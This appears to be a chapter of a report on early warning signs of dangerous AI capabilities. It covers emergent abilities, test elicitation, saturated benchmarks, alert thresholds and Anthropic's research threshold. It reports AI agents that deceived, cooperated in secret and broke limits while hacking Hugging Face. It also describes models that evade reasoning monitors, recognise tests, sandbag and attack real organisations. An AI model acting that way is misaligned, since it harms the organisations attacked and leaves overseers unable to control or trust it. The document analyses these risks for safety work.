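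OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra feels that it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking control of the AI company. In late August, Cotra thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

"More than halfway" can't be a measurement, because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. The incident is also less alarming than it first sounds, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, had removed its usual safeguards and had given them tasks that may have had no solution. One reader of Cotra's article suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that secrecy and manipulation helped them do it. That seems a fair description of their motives, but it is only partly reassuring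 because agents with an ordinary goal could do great harm by the same means.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that present models have power as a goal, but much stronger evidence that capable agents under pressure can cooperate, deceive and ignore limits on a scale that even an experienced investigator did not expect. It also supports the objection to relying on lists of abilities, because ExploitGym scores how well a single agent exploits a software flaw, and no such score would have shown what 1,200 agents could do together.

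OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company also temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might conceal their actions better.

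## How a sign can be missed or misread

OpenAI failed to act on the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face partly because different people held different pieces of the evidence. In other cases the evidence itself is misleading. A test can give a low score to a model that has a dangerous ability, or suggest rapid progress when there has been little.

### Jumps in ability

Tracking a skill by its test scores gives warning only if the scores start to rise before the skill becomes dangerous. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave reasons to doubt that they will. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached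 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on their list.

Even when the largest model of the day fails a test, a larger one with a similar design may pass it. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters, later beat chance without any major change of design.

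*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. As with the ten-step attack, a model with accuracy p at each step succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy at each step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of completing the task |
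|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model must get every one right to succeed. If its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% takes it from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not, while the number of mistakes falls steadily. The early progress is easy to miss, because an evaluator who ran the task 100 times with the 90% model would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

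Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

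The jumps are still dangerous, since a hacker needs the whole attack to work. But evaluators who score individual steps, as AISI does in its attack simulations, can detect the danger in advance. If a model's error rate per step halves every six months, they have about 20 months to watch its accuracy rise from 90% to 99%.

Some jumps remain whichever scoring rule is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looks at training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models started to improve only once their loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The 2025 survey lists other jumps that remain when answers can earn partial credit, including those in modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

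Chance may explain part of what is left. Developers set a network's parameters to random values before training, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) found that these values can decide whether a model learns a skill. They took a small language model, reset its last layer in 80 different ways and trained each copy on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer them and the rest scored near zero. When the share was above 20%, all 80 copies learned to answer them. The probability of learning the skill rose gradually with the share of MMLU questions, even though each individual copy either learned it or didn't.

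Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw the same thing during training. They followed ten differently initialised copies of each of five small models. Copies of the same size learned a simple repetition task at very different times, and some of the smallest never did. Those that learned it did so abruptly, when parts of the network began to attend to the relevant earlier words. A developer can afford to train its largest model only once or a few times, so it may see no sign of an ability in one model and find it fully formed in the next, even though the odds of learning it had been improving all along.

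Predicting jumps is therefore possible in principle, but it takes more than extending a line of scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method that does not rely on such steady improvement. Researchers give weak models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They vary the amount of extra training and extrapolate back to none to estimate how good a model must be to show the ability unaided. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this works for models that use up to four times as much computing power as those tested. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times a year), the method gives about a year's warning, or less if algorithms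 also improve.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computing power. It measures how well a model predicts each next word of an expert's written solution, since a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right step when given the steps before it. From early in training, the method could forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of other methods.

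Looking inside the network may also help. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used internal patterns that form beforehand to predict when small models would gain an ability. One pattern was a poor sign on its own, because in an artificial language where it was useful for other reasons, it also appeared in all ten training runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A rule that required a combination of internal signs gave no false alarms. But Howe's method applies only to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and none of these methods can warn of an ability that nobody has thought to name.

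### Tests that stop too early

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the same model may do better with other tools, more computing power or further training. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators who put too little effort into elicitation can miss an ability the model already has.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a test can understate a model's capability by limiting its tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold difference amounts to 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate the difference equals about 13 months of progress.

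The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI says this is because newer models make better use of extra computing power and because tasks that take people longer require more tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks, which matter most for early warning. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

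The size of the gap depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine, hacking and expert knowledge. Larger compute budgets helped a good deal in hacking and mathematics, but on medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra compute helps most when a model can check its results. In the hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, which is realistic for hacking but would not be for medicine. Tests with small budgets are therefore most likely to underrate models in hacking, one of the fields where the danger is nearest.

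The scaffold, the program used to run a model, also affects its scores, so comparisons between models can go wrong if evaluators use different scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that published scores reflect both what a model can do and what its scaffold lets it do, and that forecasts based on those scores have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model.

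The remedy is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, and to publish the whole curve of score against budget. In an earlier AISI study, a single run cost under $1 on average for easier hacking challenges but nearly $100 for a few of the hardest, and a reliable estimate takes many tasks with several runs each. Even so, this costs little compared with training a frontier model. No budget can cover tools invented after the test, which is one argument for safety margins.

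Developers also have little incentive to test thoroughly, since a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, worried about false negatives, in which a developer puts a model in too low a risk class. Kasirzadeh suggested making developers financially responsible for the accuracy of their classifications, and pointed out that several models could be dangerous together even if each is below the limit on its own. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test later illustrated this combined danger.

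### Evaluation awareness

Better elicitation relies on the model trying to do well. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or deliberately do badly in a test of a dangerous skill.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

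This makes the reassuring scores harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 2.8% of the time. A successor with the same two rates that recognises 95% of tests will score 1.45%, so it will seem to misbehave about half as often. If the successor also scored 2.8%, and still misbehaved in only 1% of the tests it recognised, it would have to misbehave 37% of the time when it took a situation to be real.

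Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, as with the Claude models that attacked real organisations after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every measured rate. It would be better to build tests from records of real use, and to compare how a model behaves when it does and doesn't appear to suspect a test.

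Deliberate underperformance calls for different checks. Evaluators have reason to suspect it if a model fails easy hacking tasks but passes harder ones that need the same skills. They can also train the model further on the skill, since a model that was hiding an ability should improve after very little training. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model on the verge of the ability might improve just as quickly, but the difference hardly matters for early warning, because in both cases the danger is closer than the score implied. Patel and colleagues' method may also help. It measures the probabilities a model gives to an expert's words instead of asking for an answer, which probably makes deliberate underperformance harder, although they did not design it for that purpose.

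### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that its scores no longer distinguish them. A model that improves from 96% to 99% has eliminated three quarters of its errors, but the line on a chart looks almost flat. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model can score above 97% only by learning the mistakes. Saturation hid part of the large increase in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview.

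Very low test scores can also mislead. Most of the model copies that Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture with only 5% MMLU questions scored near zero, worse than random guessing, because they hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. Their scores were therefore almost useless for judging what they knew.

When a test saturates, evaluators write a harder one, but joining the old results to the new ones can distort the trend. Introducing the harder test before the old one saturates helps, because the same models can then be scored on both.

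Leaked benchmark questions and answers can inflate a model's score. Once they are on the internet, they can end up in the text that developers use for training, without anybody intending to cheat. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and can solve half of the rest by its own ability. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. A model with the same ability and no memorised answers will score 50%, so a chart of the scores will show a 15-point advance even though ability has not improved.

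Keeping questions unpublished is the obvious way to prevent models from seeing them in training, and the "First Proof" problems follow this approach. Close variants of old questions, like those in Humanity's First Exam, also help. But when a test is secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the official answers are correct.

### Unreleased models

Even if every public model were tested perfectly, outsiders would still learn late about capabilities that appear first in internal models. For example, internal models found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

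The delay matters more when progress is fast. With public models at 27 hours and horizons doubling every 3.6 months, internal models that are three months ahead have a horizon of about 48 hours, and those six months ahead about 86 hours. With a six-month delay, the public gets only six months' warning from a sign that the company could see a year ahead.

A change in the delay can also look like a change in the speed of progress. Suppose public models trail internal ones by three months in January and by six months the following January. The public has seen nine months of progress in twelve, and will conclude that AI has slowed by a quarter, even though progress inside the companies has not slowed. When a company releases models sooner than it used to, progress appears to speed up instead. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by using internal release dates, which other outsiders usually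 don't have.

### False alarms

Leaks can make progress look faster than it is by accident, and developers can produce a similar effect on purpose. A company that wants its model to have a longer time horizon can write or buy exercises similar to METR's and train the model on them, because a description of each task in METR's main set is public, as *How to game the METR plot* notes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the tested tasks can make performance appear more predictable. A smooth trend may therefore be partly the result of developers training for the test.

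When a model's score rises because it trained on similar tasks, whether the gain is a false alarm depends on what the test was for. A model that trained on hacking contests hasn't come much closer to AGI, but it may well have become better at hacking. Evaluators can check its hacking ability by testing it on real software, and its general ability by testing it on subjects outside its training.

A new method can also bring a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose developers start by spending 1% of their training budget on the method, and each tenfold increase in that spending improves results. After two such increases, the method takes up the whole budget, and spending on it can then grow only as fast as the budget does. While it lasts, the burst looks like a permanent acceleration. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 could have been such a burst, but it has lasted so far. Waiting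 to see whether a burst continues is the surest check, but it uses up lead time. Asking the developer how much of the budget the method already takes is quicker, but the developer may not answer.

Test scores can rise without much changing in the world. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability* (2026) that while time horizons grew from about one hour to five, AI went from slowing programmers down by 20% to speeding them up by about 20% in METR's studies, though these results come with many caveats. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, but any effect on employment is still hard to see.

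A lack of economic effect isn't enough reason to dismiss the scores, since people need time to learn new tools and firms need time to reorganise around them. Lewis also gives an opposite example, in which AI agents changed the way many programmers work while time horizons stayed on trend. Although the lack of economic effect is decent evidence that AI isn't yet replacing many workers, it is poor evidence about what a model could do for a small group of determined attackers, who don't need to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt.

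### Lewis's argument about scales

Lewis's main point is that most claims about acceleration assume a scale on which every step stands for the same amount of ability, and no such scale exists for ability. Temperature does have equal steps, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Test scores rank people or models without measuring how far apart they are. If one pupil answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

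The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks, but the distances it gives between models and benchmarks depend on an S-shaped curve. If the curve's slope is 1, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. Epoch AI chose this curve by convention, though a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data almost equally well. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. The index also assumes that every benchmark, from chess puzzles to programming, has a curve of the same shape, which is more doubtful.

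Benchmarks also change with the models, because designers write tests to distinguish between the best current models. Around 2024, developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The index may have come to favour the new models' strengths, which would make progress seem to speed up.

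Time horizons could have started rising faster at the same time for a related reason. METR's shortest tasks take a single action, but its longer ones take many, so a small gain in accuracy on each action produces a large gain in success, as in the 50-step example. Once models had mastered the short tasks and could improve only on the long ones, their scores would have risen faster even if their accuracy at each step had improved as steadily as before. METR's scores do begin to rise faster at about the point where the short tasks run out. If this is the reason, both measures are distorted in a similar way, and the acceleration they both show in 2024 is much weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems.

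Lewis also shows that treating hours as a direct measure of ability leads to an odd conclusion. In the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By this measure, the gain of 426 minutes between the two versions would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Part of the gain may be noise, since METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 at anywhere from under two hours to over 20, but any exponential trend eventually leads to the same conclusion.

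| Claim | Does Lewis's argument weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Two independent measures confirm that AI progress sped up in 2024 | Yes. Both may bend for the same reason |
| Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Yes. The figure compares points from different parts of an index |
| Ability is growing exponentially, or only in a straight line | Yes. Changing the scale turns one into the other |
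| One model is better than another at a type of work | Hardly. This needs only the right order |
| One company reaches another's level five months later | Hardly. Months are equal steps |
| A model can complete a particular attack | No |

Lewis calls the evidence for a shared distortion far from conclusive. The data would look much the same if newer benchmarks really did distinguish more sharply between models and the index had allowed for this correctly. A single benchmark, WeirdML, gives Lewis some support, because it distinguishes less sharply between models and showed no acceleration in 2024.

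A common reply is to measure something that matters in its own right. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes an exception for "natural" measures, such as how much faster people work with AI. Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure, because it at least reflects what an improvement is worth to buyers. But a trend may not continue even if the scale is sound. A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observed that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another commenter recommended working as engineers do, by deciding which outcome matters, such as whether a model would enable a terrorist to make a new virus, and then looking for measurements that predict it. That is good advice for most decisions about risk, which depend on whether a model can do a certain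 thing and when the next one will be able to.

It doesn't settle whether AI research is speeding up, however. The best reply there uses computing power, which Lewis accepts as having a true scale. Researchers can fix a level of performance and measure how much computing power a developer needs to reach it. If the amount falls to a third in one year and to a sixth of that in the next, efficiency has improved faster, whatever the right scale for ability. The result would still depend somewhat on the level chosen, and it would not show how much more capable the newest models are. But it would test the claim that AI is accelerating research without assuming that all points on an index are equal. Anthropic has such estimates of algorithmic progress, and they are among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

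## Monitoring the signs and deciding when to act

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the testing continued. A measurement reduces risk only if people have decided beforehand which results they will act on, what they will do and who is responsible. AI companies have published such rules since 2023. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its most important thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, so the rules can now be judged by a real case.

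### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose a company worries about models that can break into corporate networks. It picks an indicator, such as how often a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step simulated attack. It sets a capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards must be in place. If the company wants those safeguards once a model completes half its attacks, the threshold is a success rate of about 93% per step. It also sets a lower alert threshold, perhaps 70% per step, at which only 3% of attacks succeed from start to finish. When a model reaches this level, evaluators start testing more thoroughly and engineers start building the safeguards.

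The company also has to check that the safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-built rule as a pair of measurements, one of risk and one of control. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own, such as a minimum share of dangerous requests that the company's filters block. Until it does, the company should stop developing or releasing the model. The control measurement is easy to neglect. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

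Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped to popularise this approach in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments". The developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capabilities that trigger a commitment "tripwires", such as the ability to guide someone with little training through making a chemical or biological weapon.

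A tripwire gives little time to prepare if a model reaches it only once the model is already dangerous. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore proposed in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) that developers also look for "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a dangerous one requires. Developers would report each of these to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it in internal tests. The institute would guard the information more closely the nearer the ability was to the dangerous one. The proposal has the same weakness as Cremer and Whittlestone's maps of milestones, since a model may reach the dangerous ability by a route that nobody anticipated.

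Reporting can start early because a false alarm leads only to a few meetings and some extra tests. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, and recommends that staff report abilities well below the level that would halt the work. They would report at fixed intervals, each time effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of these abilities. Emergency reporting would follow the example of CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

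### How much margin an alert needs

An alert threshold must be low enough that no model can pass from below it to the dangerous level between two tests. If d is the doubling time of the ability, t the time between tests, and e the factor by which a test may understate the ability, then

alert level = dangerous level / (e × 2^(t/d))

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If tests are six months apart, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between them. The alert threshold must therefore be below about a third of the dangerous level. If poor elicitation may hide half of a model's ability (e = 2), the threshold must be below about a sixth of that level.

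| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe alert level | Highest safe level if tests may miss a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10-fold | 10% of the dangerous level | 5% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% | 16% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 56% | 28% |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 82% | 41% |

If a company considers a time horizon of 167 hours (one working month) dangerous, tests every six months and allows a twofold safety margin, it should set its alert at about 26 hours. Public models have already reached 27 hours, so the company should be on alert now, even though the level it considers dangerous is still about six times higher.

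The alert levels in the table allow no time to respond. If safeguards take three months to install, the company has to add those months to the interval, which lowers the alert to 9% of the dangerous level, or about 15 hours. A factor of two may also be too small an allowance. In AISI's hacking tests, horizons were seven times as long when models could use more tokens, and a gap of that size would lower the six-month alert to below 5%.

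This arithmetic works for hours and computing power, but a test score of 20% does not necessarily represent a third of the ability behind a score of 60%. For such scores, evaluators can measure the margin in months. Adding the six months between tests to the 3.6 months equivalent to a factor of two gives 9.6 months. Evaluators then need a forecast of the score that models are likely to reach 9.6 months before the dangerous one, and the alert should be set at that score.

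Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the next threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced the buffer in October 2024 with an informal estimate of how far models might improve, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than improve their tests.

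Both reasons are understandable, but a rough margin is still better than none, and the case for a large one has grown. A fixed margin fails when AI research speeds up, which is when people most need it. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, which a sixfold buffer covers comfortably. If AI doubles the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, and the same buffer is too small.

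Developers can avoid this by testing after a set amount of progress instead of a set time. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that the trigger for new tests was a doubling of effective compute at OpenAI, a fourfold rise at Anthropic and a sixfold rise at Google DeepMind. With ninefold yearly growth, tests would be due about every 4, 8 and 10 months respectively, and twice as often if the pace doubles. Such triggers are imperfect because developers have to estimate effective compute, and a model can gain ability from new tools without further training.

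### What three companies have promised on automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The thresholds in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which Anthropic says was still in force on December 2.

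| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for full automation | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI abilities improve at twice the old pace, plausibly because of AI | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost | Stronger security, logging of all AI development, alignment checks and outside review |
| OpenAI | "High": help worth a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. "Critical": a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Critical": an AI research scientist better than any human | Tighter security at High. At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
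| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than it has been historically | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. It might meet Google DeepMind's threshold, depending on what "substantially" means. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's levels as not reached. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's or whether Google interprets its threshold more strictly.

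OpenAI's High level is instead based on how much help researchers get. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. OpenAI's measure should therefore react earlier, which is useful for an alert. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September sounds close to that level, though an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer.

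Of the three, only Google DeepMind builds a margin into its framework. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic says in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds to the one for automated research "may be sensible", but it does not set any.

Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

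Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

The low marks are less serious than they look, because the other industries have had decades to develop their rules. The study also graded companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But some of the gaps matter directly for early warning. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words that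 can't be measured, such as "severe". Many said only that they "may consider" a pause. Outsiders can't use such language to predict what a company will do at a threshold, or to show afterwards that it broke its commitments.

### Anthropic's threshold in practice

Anthropic's rule on faster research is more precise than most but still proved hard to apply. The first of its two conditions is that Anthropic must observe or expect AI abilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

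Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate. For example, if new ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI then doubled it, the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but it leaves out the risk of sabotage. In this example AI would be doing much of the work of building its successors, and a model inclined to sabotage that work would have the same opportunities whether or not the overall pace had changed.

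The events that followed took less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The revised threshold takes effect |
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report puts the effect of AI on its research below a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold |
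| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

The August report rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because the models had saturated Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, but the private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public statement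 was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It seems to use "early warning threshold" to mean the doubling rule, which would normally give warning of full automation. The two judgments are compatible because this kind of warning is supposed to come while the risk is low.

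The available estimates are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress was 1.9, with an interval that reached 2.8. At the same relative precision, a company could be confident of being below 2 only if its best estimate was below about 1.4. An alert set at 1.4 would have gone off before the August report. Anthropic instead compared its best estimate with 2 itself, which helped delay the warning even though the uncertainty was a reason to give it earlier.

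In early November, Cotra compared METR's findings with the text of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic issued its declaration within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the declaration can be true even if Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet the threshold, because Anthropic based it on the models it expects and its overall pace, not on what current models have done. The policy allows this, since the rule covers expected progress. Acting on an expectation is the right way to use an early warning. But the declaration came nearly four months after July 15, slightly longer than time horizons now take to double.

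Anthropic's next obligations may also depend on whether the company's pace or a particular model has crossed the threshold. Its policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no single model has, it isn't clear that the requirement applies. The next risk report is due by about mid-February 2027.

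Anthropic finished one part of its planned response on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This part is a system that automatically searches for ways around the company's filters against biological weapons. Other parts are more ambitious, such as unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers and complete, centralised logs of AI development. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public aims by which the company will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

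The pause went further than the policy required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced it so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development. The pause keeps new models away from people who might misuse them and may free staff to work on safeguards. But the threshold concerns what models do inside the company, and pausing general release doesn't by itself stop them from speeding up research there. The pause also leaves public models further behind internal ones, so outsiders will learn less from the models they can test.

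### Who can see the evidence

No outsider could have applied Anthropic's threshold with public data alone. Applying it requires scores for unreleased models, the dates when staff began using them, estimates of algorithmic progress and some idea of how much research AI carries out. Only the developer has all this information, and it also faces the adverse consequences if it concludes that it has crossed a threshold.

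Outside assessors can correct for that interest, but the developer decides how much they see. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then edit. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal risk report for their October review. For the November assessment of AI research, METR saw far more and kept control of its conclusions. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could at least disclose which redactions mattered.

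Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's review of the February risk report gives some reason to trust that judgment, because it includes criticism that a reviewer trying only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it only because later tests also supported it.

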